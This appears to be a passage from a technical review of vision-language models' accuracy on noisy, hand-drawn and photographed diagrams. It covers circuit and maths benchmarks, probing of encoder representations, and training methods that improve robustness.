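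The model reached its final scores of 89% to 92% with human help. In each hand-drawn set, a person proofread about 15 descriptions and commented on 8 to 12 solutions. For a student who simply uploads the drawing, the relevant range is 61% to 71%.

Most of Gemini's errors came from getting a source's polarity or a current's direction wrong. In the earlier test of 83 problems, with printed diagrams where needed, it failed 17. Chen and colleagues attribute six failures to reversed source polarity, five to a wrong current direction, two to wrong connections and five to the analysis itself (one problem had two causes). Polarity depends on a small plus sign or arrowhead, so a model can trace every wire correctly and still get the sign of the answer wrong. Blur or specks may destroy these marks while leaving the wires visible.

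After retries and human corrections, 24 of the 264 answers on hand-drawn diagrams were still wrong. Eleven of these errors came from misreading the circuit, six from misinterpreting a circuit that Gemini had described correctly, four from faulty reasoning, two from misread curves and one from arithmetic. Misreadings are probably overrepresented because the check cannot detect them reliably. Gemini's solution and the simulation start from the same description, so a wrong description can lead both to the same wrong answer.

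The experiment cannot show which feature of a drawing matters. Different researchers drew the four sets, so the lower score on lined paper may reflect the handwriting rather than the lines. The drawings were also scans or screenshots, so they lacked the shadows and creases of a phone photograph.

A further test suggests that printed diagrams in an unfamiliar style may cause more errors than hand-drawn ones in a familiar style. On 43 problems from another textbook, all with clean printed diagrams, Gemini described only 72% of the circuits correctly, a lower share than in any hand-drawn set. The researchers had developed their pipeline on the first textbook. The second puts current arrows inside the wires, colours its components and sometimes represents unknown parts by irregular filled shapes. Its problems are also different and its circuits slightly larger, so style may not explain the whole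 gap.

### How hard clean circuit diagrams are

*CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on more than 8,000 circuit problems with undamaged images. On a task that required listing which parts of a circuit are joined, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%, Claude Sonnet 4 88% and GPT-4o 70%, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-27B scored 24%. All eight scored at least 90% on identifying and counting components, so recognising the symbols is much easier than working out how they connect.

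Gemini's perfect score seems to conflict with its 27% on Berman and Deng's single-colour wires. One possible reason is that Akbari and colleagues generated some of their circuits on a regular grid, where connected parts are close together and a model can often infer the connections from position alone.

Reading the circuit correctly also doesn't guarantee a solution. On 2,023 textbook and course problems without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 70% and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 35%. When the models had to derive a formula for each of 5,020 newly generated circuits, their scores fell to 19% and 6%. In 100 attempts at one type of derivation, Gemini identified all the components 97% of the time but calculated the output impedance correctly only 8% of the time.

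Some scores on clean images are as low as 6%, so a noise test would have little room to show a further drop (the floor effect). Even Gemini would make many of the same errors on damaged textbook circuits as on clean ones.

### When a crossing looks like a junction

On most circuit diagrams, two wires that cross are connected only if a dot marks the crossing. A speck of noise on a crossing can look like a dot, and blur can make a real dot hard to see. Suppose the wires from B and C cross in the earlier logic diagram for (A & B) | ~C. A reader who mistakes the crossing for a junction treats B and C as one signal, so the formula becomes (A & B) | ~B, which simplifies to A | ~B.

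Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *VLM-CAD* that models commonly made this mistake on 122 visually noisy schematics, which are detailed diagrams of analogue circuits. The models also miscounted transistors connected in parallel. The researchers compared four general VLMs with Image2Net, a specialised program that detects components and then follows the lines between them. They had trained its component detector on 2,268 schematics without noise.

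They measured two things. Functional accuracy is the percentage of schematics for which a model names the right type of circuit. The connectivity score tests the wiring. It treats the circuit as a graph, a set of points with links between them, and measures how much editing would turn the model's graph into the correct one. If K is the total cost of the edits (roughly the number of points and links to add, remove or change), the score is

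S = 1 / log₁₀(10 + K).

A perfect graph has an edit cost K of 0 and scores 1. An edit cost of 10 gives a score of 0.77, and a cost of 90 gives 0.5. The last column below converts each average score back into an edit cost. The true average costs are at least this high, because the score falls more slowly as K grows.

| System | Circuit type correct | Connectivity score | Equivalent edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
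| Image2Net | 68.9% | 0.812 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.9% | 0.660 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2% | 0.610 | 34 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.5% | 0.592 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.2% | 0.575 | 45 |

The VLMs trail Image2Net by more than their scores suggest. A score of 0.66 against 0.81 corresponds to about three times as much editing. Even an empty answer scores above zero, because its edit cost is the number of points and links in the correct graph. For a circuit with 45 points and links in total, an empty answer scores 0.57, about the same as Qwen3-VL's average. Readers can therefore infer little from the scores about how much of the wiring the VLMs read correctly without knowing what empty answers would score on the same 122 schematics.

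Gemini 3 Flash almost always recognised the type of circuit but got much of its wiring wrong. An amplifier has a characteristic overall shape, so a model can name it without tracing every wire. A test that only requires a model to name the circuit in a damaged diagram could therefore make the model look robust even if it could not solve the circuit.

Pan and colleagues did not test clean versions of the same schematics, so their results don't show how much the noise hurt performance. Image2Net did best on the wiring even though its training images had no noise. Those images came from the same competition as the test images, which may have helped.

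A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that a dense schematic can hurt performance even when the image is clean. Gemma-4-31B chose component sizes for two amplifiers, using a text list of the connections either alone or with the schematic. For one amplifier, the results were worse with the schematic, which the researchers compare to a naturally adversarial image. For the other, the best results with and without the schematic were nearly equal. Each condition had only five trials.

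### Two thousand photographs of homework

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MATHREAL*, a different team from the one behind GeoBench, collected 2,000 mathematics questions that users had photographed with their phones. The questions are in Chinese and range from primary to high school. Each photograph contains both the text and the figure, so the model has to read everything from the image. People labelled every photograph for 14 kinds of defect:

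| Group | Defects |
|---|---|
| Image quality | blur, bad exposure, shadow, glare |
| Perspective | quarter or half turns, smaller tilts, oblique camera angle, bent paper |
| Irrelevant content | handwritten question, print from the other side, marks on the text, marks on the figure, handwritten answers, handwritten working |

MathReal's collection started with 1.5 million images. A photograph qualified only if GPT-4o, a Doubao model from ByteDance and Qwen2.5-VL-72B all classified it as containing one complete question with an essential figure. This filter probably excluded many of the worst photographs, because a model cannot confirm that a question is complete if it cannot read it. MathReal may therefore understate how much poor photographs reduce models' accuracy in everyday use.

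The researchers tested 40 multimodal models on a subset of 480 photographs. The best, Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro, scored 53.9%, followed by Doubao-seed-1.6 with 51.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 51.1%. GPT-4o scored 23.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 14.7%. These scores include partial credit for questions with several parts. When every part had to be correct, the best model scored 41.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40.8%, a difference of one question.

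Bad photography may not account for all the errors behind a score of 53.9%. To separate its effect from other causes, the researchers found cleaner copies of 175 questions on the web and tested 24 models on both versions. These are the scores for seven of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Photograph | Clean copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 20.1 | 31.8 | 11.7 |
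| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 56.2 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 31.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.7 | 32.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 62.9 | 59.9 | −3.0 |

(The paper's text gives Claude's gain as 11.8 points.) Of the 24 models, 21 did better on the clean copies, and the average gain was 6 points. This is good evidence that ordinary photographs make such questions harder for most models. But Claude still failed about two thirds of the clean questions, so most of its failures on the photographs have other causes. A change of about 3 points is only five questions and could easily be chance.

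The pairs also don't isolate the effect of image damage. A clean copy from the web may use a different layout, and a model may have seen it in training. The photograph may include a student's solution that the clean copy lacks. Feng and colleagues report that handwritten answers and marks on the figure slightly helped Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such marks aren't perturbations as defined here, because they can make the answer easier to find. They could also help explain why the two models gained nothing from clean copies, although the researchers credit Doubao's result to training on phone photographs.

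### Sideways pages and misread text

Rotation affected some models much more than others. When a response counted as correct only if every part of the question was right, rotation lowered accuracy by about 25 points for Claude Sonnet 4 in thinking mode and 20 points for Doubao-seed-1.6, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The two large drops are much larger than those from GeoBench's rotations of up to 20°, but MathReal's "rotation" label means that the page is sideways or upside down, which also makes the text harder to read.

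The size of these drops is uncertain because the rotated photographs are only some of the 175, and a sideways page may also be blurred or in shadow. A 25-point loss would be most of Claude's score, which was only 31.8% on all the clean copies even with partial credit. The researchers suggest that Gemini and Qwen saw many rotated images in training, but did not test this. A direct test would be to turn each photograph upright and ask the same questions again.

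Much of the weaker models' difficulty was in reading the question rather than the figure. The researchers added a typed copy of the question to the photograph, and then a written description of the figure. The scores are for the 480 photographs.

| Model | Photograph only | Plus typed question | Plus typed question and figure description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 5.4 | 45.8 | 57.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 16.5 | 40.5 | 46.9 |
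| GPT-4o | 23.0 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| o3 | 35.4 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.1 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 53.9 | 61.7 | 64.1 |

The typed question raised Claude's score by 24 points, and the description of the figure added only 6 more. Grok-4 gained 40 points from the typed question alone. Its 5.4% score is therefore a poor measure of its ability to understand geometry figures, and a large part of MathReal's difficulty seems to be reading photographed Chinese text. The figure descriptions may be more important than they look, because they were added after the typed questions had already made some problems solvable.

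Adding both typed text and descriptions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51% on the photographs to only 66%. Its other errors remained even when it no longer depended on the image.

The researchers examined 100 complete failures from each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro. Reasoning errors were the largest group, at over a third of the cases. Misread text and misread figures together made up 40% to 50%. The remaining failures were calculation errors, invented facts, and refusals or other non-answers. Many of the misread figures were probably not due to the photography, since these two models did no better on clean copies.

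The results give little evidence that real photographs hurt coordinate reading the most. On the 43 questions about graphs of functions, o3 scored 12 points lower than on plane geometry, but GPT-4o scored 1 point higher and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 2 points lower. The two sets of questions also differ in difficulty, and without a comparison of clean and photographed graphs, the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effect of the camera.

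### Simulated photographs of typeset problems

For *VisTIRA*, Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026) typeset 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection that ranges from standard exercises to olympiad questions, and saved them as images. They then made imitation photographs by applying random combinations of blur, noise, altered brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, a paper tint and a slight rotation. These changes are both photometric and spatial, as in Burger and colleagues' simulated photocopy. Because the images were made from text, every damaged image has an exact clean counterpart, which MathReal does not provide. The scores are percentages.

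| Model | Plain text | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.94 | 73.94 | 72.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.19 | 58.77 | 59.26 |

GPT-5 scored 1.3 points lower with the noise, a loss of about 65 of the 5,000 problems. This small drop is probably real, since it would be statistically significant unless more than about 1,100 answers changed between right and wrong. Qwen's gain of about 25 problems is most likely chance, because it would be significant only if fewer than about 160 answers changed.

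Khaki and colleagues attribute Qwen's stability to the model already struggling so much with layout and formulas that noise adds no further errors. But Qwen solved 59% of the clean images, so noise could still have lowered its accuracy considerably. A simpler explanation is that the damaged text remained legible.

Turning the text into an image lowered GPT-5's score by 6.0 points and Qwen's by 5.4, far more than damaging the image did. The researchers write that the gap between text and image scores is larger for smaller models, but Qwen's gap is larger only as a share of its plain-text score (8.4% against 7.5% for GPT-5). Some of the gap may come from mistakes in the conversion, because a language model wrote the typesetting code.

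Typeset text is easier to read from a degraded image than a figure is, because much of it is redundant. If blur hides one letter of "triangle", the other letters and the rest of the sentence still identify the word. Even in a formula, misreading x² + 5x + 6 = 0 as x² + 5x + 8 = 0 gives an equation with no real solutions, which is a warning sign in a school exercise. A misread wire often gives no such warning, because connecting a resistor to the wrong point usually produces another circuit that is just as easy to solve.

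Text is also easy to transcribe. GPT-5 scored 77.5% when given only a transcript of the clean images, made by a separate text-recognition program, which was higher than its score with the images themselves. Circuits and geometry figures have no equally standard transcript. A program first has to decide which lines meet and which labels belong to them, and noise can disturb those decisions.

A Karnaugh map has features of both text and figures. A program can transcribe its digits row by row, but one missing digit can shift the rest of the row into the wrong columns.

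## What changes inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer about a damaged diagram, the encoder may have lost information about a wire, or the language model may have received that information and failed to use it. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the vectors inside open models. The encoder and the language model each process vectors in a series of steps called layers, and researchers can record the vectors after each one.

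### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these internal vectors to test whether they contain a particular fact. For a vector h, it computes one score for each possible answer,

scores = Wh + b,

and picks the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the model unchanged. Suppose that half of the training diagrams have an arrow from A to B and half have one from B to A. If the probe can then tell the two apart on new diagrams, the vectors contain information about the arrow's direction. If it can't, the information may still be there in a more complicated form, or spread over several vectors.

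Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, used probes on computer-generated diagrams of five labelled shapes (nodes) with arrows (edges) between them. Their first probes relied on shortcuts. A probe for the colour of node A scored 100% at some positions by outputting whatever colour was in its own patch, whether or not the patch belonged to node A. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams with no node A, for which the correct output was "absent". The table shows the percentage of questions their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered correctly, and where the probes could read the same facts.

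| Question | Guessing | Model | Where probes read the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | encoder, near the node |
| Shape of node A | 20.0 | 78.4 | encoder, near the node |
| Number of edges | 20.0 | 83.8 | encoder, almost everywhere |
| Colour of the edge between A and B | 12.5 | 80.6 | mainly at the question's words |
| Whether A and B share an edge | 50.0 | 81.2 | mainly at the question's words |
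| Direction of that edge | 50.0 | 53.9 | mainly at the question's words |
| Whether a two-step path leads from A to B | 50.0 | 55.9 | weakly, at the question's words |

Colour and shape became easier to read from the vectors as they passed through the encoder. Most facts about edges could be read from individual encoder vectors only at near-chance accuracy, but became readable in the language model, at the words in the question that name the nodes. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) found a similar pattern for the positions of objects in photographs. In that study, altering a model's vectors changed its answers only when the alteration was made at the word for the object and pointed in the right spatial direction.

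The model got 46% of the edge directions wrong, even though probes could read the direction. But Yoshida and colleagues count a fact as readable if the probe does better than guessing, so the probe may not read it reliably. They also use the best result from many positions, which could be above 50% by luck.

A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained only the language model on 4,900 diagrams, and accuracy on edge direction rose from 53.9% to 70.8%. As in Qiu and colleagues' experiment with rotated sketches, the unchanged encoder must already have supplied the information needed for this gain. Accuracy on two-step paths rose by only 3 points, but it rose by 12 when the researchers also trained the encoder. The encoder therefore seems to cause some of the errors on paths.

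A fact can also be present in the vectors without affecting the answer. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues took the vectors from which a probe could read a fact and replaced them with an uninformative average, then compared the result with replacing the same number of vectors at random. At the encoder's last layer, replacing the probe-readable vectors lowered accuracy by 56 points more than random replacement on node shape, and by 33 points more on edge colour. On whether two nodes share an edge, the extra drop was at most 2.5 points at any layer tested, although the model's 81% accuracy was high enough for a much larger drop. The model probably combines several vectors to decide whether two nodes are connected, which a probe on one vector cannot do. This is an inference, but it would make sense because a connection depends on a whole line.

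A similar gap appeared on flowcharts, where the model scored exactly 50.0% on both edge direction and paths, as if it gave the same answer every time.

### Grids that the encoder can read

The gap between encoder and answer is larger for coloured grids. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid with a key that assigned a number to each colour, and asked for the numbers in order. With three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B got 71% of the cells right on 4 × 4 grids, the size of a four-input Karnaugh map, but 35% on 12 × 12 grids, about the same as guessing. A probe on the same model's encoder read every cell correctly on grids as large as 32 × 32. The encoder's output therefore almost certainly contained the information needed for the 12 × 12 cells that the model got wrong.

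This probe was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and it was trained on grids, while the model had to answer without such training. This difference in training may explain some of the gap. The model's errors were also more frequent towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that it lost track of its position while writing out the numbers. Stronger models do much better on small grids. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, transcribed 97% of the 9 × 9 grids without error.

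### How far the vectors move

None of these experiments used damaged images. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, compared a model's vectors for clean and perturbed photographs. If e is the vector for the clean image and e′ the one for the perturbed image, the drift is

drift = 1 − cos(e, e′),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The drift is 0 if they point in the same direction. For comparison, the researchers also measured the distance between randomly chosen, unrelated images, which averaged 0.228. The results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about pictures.

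| Change | Answers that changed | Drift, as a share of the distance between unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 4% |
| Padding or cropping by 4 to 16 pixels | 6.5% | 5% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 7.9% | 5% |
| Rotation by 30° | 12.2% | 9% |
| Added text such as "Answer is B" | 19.2% | 78% |

Wani and colleagues emphasise that drift can approach the distance between unrelated images while the answer stays the same. This applies only to the added text, which always named an option the model had not chosen. The 78% figure averages cases where the answer changed with cases where it didn't. Even if drift had equalled the distance between unrelated images whenever the answer changed, it would still average about 72% of that distance when the answer stayed the same.

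However, the 78% comes from vectors averaged over the words of a freely written reply, while the researchers determined the model's choice separately, by comparing the probabilities of the options. The model may have kept its choice and only phrased its reply differently. The effect was also much smaller in another model, Gemma-3-4B, where the added text caused a drift of 18%. There is no sign that geometric changes, which are closer to a warped worksheet, make the model treat the image as an unrelated one.

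Drift also doesn't show whether an answer gets worse. The sideways shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, a net loss of only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. The rotations turned 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right, a net loss of 1.8 points. Some of the questions are about spatial relations, so rotating the image may have changed which answer is correct for a few of them.

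On MMMU, which requires more reasoning, Gemma-3-12B lost 2.0 points from added text, 1.6 from rotation and 0.9 from shifts. Wani and colleagues argue that perturbations harm reasoning when they disrupt how a model combines coarse shapes with fine detail. In separate tests on SEED-Bench, noise in the fine detail changed answers about as often as noise in the coarse shapes. This suggests that the model needs both, but it doesn't suggest that rotation causes harm by disrupting how the model combines them.

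### Encoder, connector and answer

*Response Wide Shut?*, by Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), compared how image damage affects object recognition at three stages: the encoder's output, the connector's output (which they call the projection) and the written answer. They trained linear probes on the first two stages and applied four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur and artificial snow to photographs of common objects. The table shows the percentage of objects that the probes or the model identified correctly, first on clean and then on damaged images.

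| Model | Encoder | Connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |

The written answers lost the least accuracy, so Chandhok and colleagues call the response the most robust stage. They add that it may only appear robust because much of the visual information never reaches it. The table supports this caution, since the written answers on damaged images are still the least accurate of the three stages in every model. BLIP-2's score may also have stayed stable because it had little room to fall, as the model misnamed most objects even on clean images.

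For InstructBLIP, the ranking also depends on how one measures the response. A probe on the language model's output lost 4.5 points, more than the probes on the encoder and connector did.

The researchers call the connector the least robust stage, but in the two LLaVA models its score fell less than a point further than the encoder's. So most of the harm from noise and blur seems to occur in the encoder, at least for recognising objects.

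The same probes would be a poor way to test whether a model can still locate a digit. Asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another on clean images, LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74% correctly, while the probe on its encoder scored only 50.5%. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, and a similar language model without the image scored about 26%, no better than guessing, so the encoder's output must have contained more about position than the probe found. The probe probably missed this information because Chandhok and colleagues averaged all the patch vectors before training it, which removes much of the information about where things are. They conclude instead that the encoder captures arrangement poorly and that the language model makes up for some of the loss.

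### Do broken patches explain the harm?

Strong warps and resampling did more harm than most photometric changes in VLM-RobustBench, which none of these comparisons explains. Saxena and colleagues suggest that when a spatial change rearranges the contents of a patch, the patch may no longer resemble those the encoder learned to interpret. Photometric changes, they argue, keep the local arrangement intact. This is a hypothesis, and they did not examine any vectors.

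The hypothesis could refer to two mechanisms. In the first, a shape falls across a patch border, so the model has to reassemble it from two vectors. In the second, a patch's contents look unfamiliar, wherever the borders are. The predictions below for circuits and Karnaugh maps are inferences from these mechanisms, not published results.

In a model that divides images into patches 16 pixels wide, a horizontal wire 600 pixels long crosses about 37 patch borders. Tilting the wire by 5° raises one end by about 52 pixels and adds roughly three crossings. If each crossing carries a small risk of error, the tilt should add little to the total risk. The risk should be greater where two wires run close together, because the model could match a wire in one patch with the wrong wire in the next. Glass blur could cause such a mismatch by moving the ink near a border.

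When a digit is near a cell border, one vector can mix the digit with the border or with ink from the next cell. Moving the map changes which digits are mixed this way, but not necessarily how many. If a digit is 20 pixels wide and each visual token covers 32 pixels, a vertical token border cuts through about 63% of digits at random positions, in both clean and shifted images. If splitting digits were the only effect, shifting the map should therefore make some answers worse and others better, with little change in the average. Wani and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the gains and losses from their shifts nearly cancelled out. The large average drops from elastic distortion need another cause, such as unfamiliar patch contents.

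Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that patch borders matter. They kept the image at 512 × 512 pixels, varied the number of cells and found that probes were more accurate on cells inside a single patch than on cells split between patches. Accuracy was higher at 48 × 48 cells than at similar sizes. Patch borders split 56% of the cells at 48 × 48, compared with about 87% at 47 × 47 or 49 × 49.

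But aligning cells with patches can also hurt performance. Performance was worse on 64 × 64 grids than on slightly smaller or larger ones, although no cell in a 64 × 64 grid is split between patches. The researchers attribute this to every cell touching a patch border, whereas grids of the neighbouring sizes have some cells entirely inside a patch. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) likewise found that models count a grid's cells less well when the cell borders line up with the patch borders.

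Patch borders probably don't affect the encoder on grids as coarse as a Karnaugh map. In a 20 × 20 grid of this size, every cell is wider than a patch and patch borders cut through all of them, yet the probes read at least 99.9% correctly. The 4 × 4 grids line up exactly with both the patches and the tokens of Qwen3-VL-8B, which still got 29% of the cells wrong, so those errors cannot come from borders splitting the cells. However, the strokes of digits are much thinner than coloured cells, so digits may be more sensitive to the borders.

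Several results on whole images also limit what the hypothesis can explain. A 5° tilt changes the contents of almost every patch that contains a line, but it did little harm in VLM-RobustBench. Inverting the colours, a photometric change, did about as much harm on MMBench as a vertical flip. Unfamiliar patch contents could explain the effect of inversion, but then the mechanism would not be specific to spatial changes. In a small test by Wani and colleagues on 100 photographs, blur and JPEG compression changed 8.0% and 7.4% of the answers, slightly more than the sideways shifts did on SEED-Bench.

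Wani and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring patches differ, by adding up the squared distances between their vectors. If z₁ and z₂ are the vectors of two neighbouring patches, the total is

E = Σ ‖z₁ − z₂‖².

If perturbations cause errors by breaking up the links between patches, E should change more when the answer changes. The paper reports this pattern, but the differences are tiny compared with the variation between images. For rotation, E fell less where the answer changed (67 on average) than over all images (73). Rotation may lower E because it leaves blank corners, where neighbouring patches have similar vectors.

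The missing experiment would measure accuracy as the same diagram moves across the patch borders in small steps. Wani and colleagues tested shifts of 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels, the last of which is one full patch width for Qwen3-VL, but they report only the average over all shifts. A shift of 32 pixels would preserve the contents of both the patches and the merged tokens in this model, if the system doesn't resize the image. If splitting across patches matters, accuracy on a given diagram should vary with the shift and return to its starting level at 32 and 64 pixels.

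The diagram would need wide white margins and several starting positions, because accuracy also depends on an object's position in the image. In *CIVET* (2025), LLaVA-NeXT-13B recognised shapes 83% of the time in one top corner and 90% in the other, but almost always in the lower part of the image.

At each step, probes could test whether the encoder's output still shows which gates a wire joins and which column a digit is in. The probes would have to combine several patches, since a single vector seems to contain little information about connections. If they failed when the model did, the error would likely come from the encoder, but if they still succeeded, it would more likely come from the language model. Repeating the test with glass blur or elastic distortion, at a fixed position, would separate the effect of unfamiliar patch contents from that of the borders.

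## Training and inference methods that make models more robust

The image encoder often supplies information that the language model fails to use. In the experiments on rotated sketches and arrow diagrams, training only the language model recovered much of this information. Developers may therefore be able to remove some weaknesses without redesigning the model, either by changing its training or by having it do extra work on each picture before it answers.

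### Training on altered pictures

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Matters*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on problems whose pictures they had altered in one of three ways. They placed an unrelated picture beside the original (a distractor), rotated the original by up to about 15°, or blended a faint unrelated picture I′ into the original I:

I_mix = λI + (1 − λ)I′, with λ between 0.8 and 0.95.

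At λ = 0.8, a black line from the unrelated picture appears light grey on white paper. This looks like print showing through from the back of a page, one of the defects in MathReal's photographs.

The altered pictures then went into three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. In preference training (DPO), the model received a correct and an incorrect solution, and training made the correct one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempted each problem five times. The method, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. If r is an attempt's reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), its advantage is

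A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Since the correct answer stays the same when the picture changes, the model should learn to rely on features that the change doesn't affect.

The researchers combined the three kinds of training with five datasets, which gives 15 pairs of models, trained with and without altered pictures. The model with altered pictures had the higher average score in every pair, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. (The paper speaks of about 2 percentage points, but its figures are relative gains.) These are the average gains over the 15 pairs:

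| Benchmark | Questions | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| We-Math | 1,740 | 1.0 |
| MathVerse | 3,940 | 0.7 |
| MathVision | 3,040 | 0.5 |

Any single gain of this size could be chance, but gains in 15 out of 15 cases are unlikely to be. Three stronger models gained 0.4 to 0.6 points after further training with altered pictures, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers compared them with the original models, not with models given the same extra training on normal pictures.

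To compare the changes, Li and colleagues trained separate models on GeoQA, a set of geometry problems. The table shows how many points each change added to or subtracted from the average score.

| Change during training | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Blending | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Rotation | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
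| One of these three at random | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| Extreme noise | −0.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Extreme blur | −2.8 | −10.7 | −1.0 |
| Half the picture removed | −0.1 | −3.4 | −1.0 |

The last three changes must often have destroyed the information needed for the answer, so they are not perturbations as defined here. Training on such images rewards the model for answers it cannot get from the image, which may teach it to guess from the text. After preference training with blur, the model averaged 40.4%, 9 points lower than before any training.

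Rotation did little on average, but its effect may depend on the type of problem. It raised correct geometry answers from 428 to 443 out of 1,245 and lowered correct table answers from 402 to 396 out of 956. This fits the idea that tables depend more on position, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

All these scores are for undamaged test pictures, many of them mathematical diagrams. Training on altered pictures slightly improves the model's visual mathematics, but the scores don't measure whether the model then loses less accuracy on damaged pictures, or on kinds of damage it never saw in training.

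### Mixing clean and noisy attempts

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses noisy pictures only to collect attempts during training. For each problem, the model makes six attempts with the clean picture and six with a copy that contains Gaussian noise. GRPO compares all twelve, then updates the model as if every attempt were a response to the clean picture.

Suppose all six clean attempts are right and three of the six noisy ones are wrong. With clean pictures alone, every reward would be 1 and every advantage 0, so the model would learn nothing from this problem. In the mixed group, the rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so a right attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and a wrong one gets −1.73. If the wrong attempts misread an angle because of the noise, training makes the same misreading less likely on the clean picture. Liu and colleagues also suggest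 that attempts that succeed despite the noise use more robust reasoning, which training reinforces.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,100 problems from Geometry3K, a collection of geometry exercises. The scores are percentages.

| Training | Geometry3K test problems | Average of five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO with clean pictures | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| With noisy attempts | 54.9 | 59.2 |
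| With noisy attempts, constant noise | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The image noise normally fades during training. If it stays constant, the model's responses to noisy images differ more and more from what it would write about clean ones, and training becomes unstable. Starting with too much noise also hurts. The geometry score was 54.9% at a starting strength of 500 and 39.6% at 550, and training broke down completely at 600.

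NoisyRollout's gain doesn't come only from more varied attempts. Liu and colleagues also varied the temperature in ordinary GRPO, which makes the attempts more or less random. Across six such runs, the average score over all six tests ranged from 55.5% to 56.7%, compared with 58.5% for NoisyRollout. The gains in *Vision Matters* should also be compared with this spread of about 1 point among ordinary runs. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, noisy attempts added only 0.8 points to the average of the five benchmarks.

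The encoder stayed frozen, so it produces the same vectors for a noisy picture as it did before. The improvement must come from how the rest of the model uses them. As in *Vision Matters*, the main tests use undamaged pictures, including geometry figures, so they don't measure resistance to noise or warping.

### Looking back at the picture

A model that reasons at length may read the picture at the start and then lose touch with it. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, measured how much attention a model pays to the picture as it writes each word. If a is the attention at the current word and b the average over the previous 16 words, the size of a "revisit" is

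z = max(0, a − b) / b.

Blocking attention to the image at the positions where it returned most strongly lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points at random other positions. Boosting attention to the image where such a return seemed to be missing raised accuracy by 2.9 points on questions the model had answered incorrectly. These interventions are better evidence that returning to the image improves accuracy than a correlation would be.

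RECAP gives a reasoning step more credit for a correct final answer when revisits to the picture follow it. It multiplies the step's credit by a factor slightly below 1 for every word between the step and the end, and the factor is closer to 1 for revisits. With factors of 0.90 for ordinary words and 0.99 for full revisits, a step ten words before the end keeps 35% of the credit if none of those words are revisits, and 46% if three are full revisits. This encourages the model to return to the picture as it reasons, without increasing the time it takes to answer.

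Kang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, which checks whether answers agree with the picture. They don't describe using any of the four perturbations in training, so this seems to test the model on unfamiliar ones. The scores are percentages at the strongest setting of each perturbation.

| Picture | GRPO | RECAP | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8 | 66.6 | 3.8 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 5.1 |
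| JPEG compression, quality 10 | 53.9 | 57.0 | 3.1 |
| 30% of patches missing | 52.1 | 59.0 | 6.9 |
| Unrelated icon in a corner | 58.9 | 63.2 | 4.3 |

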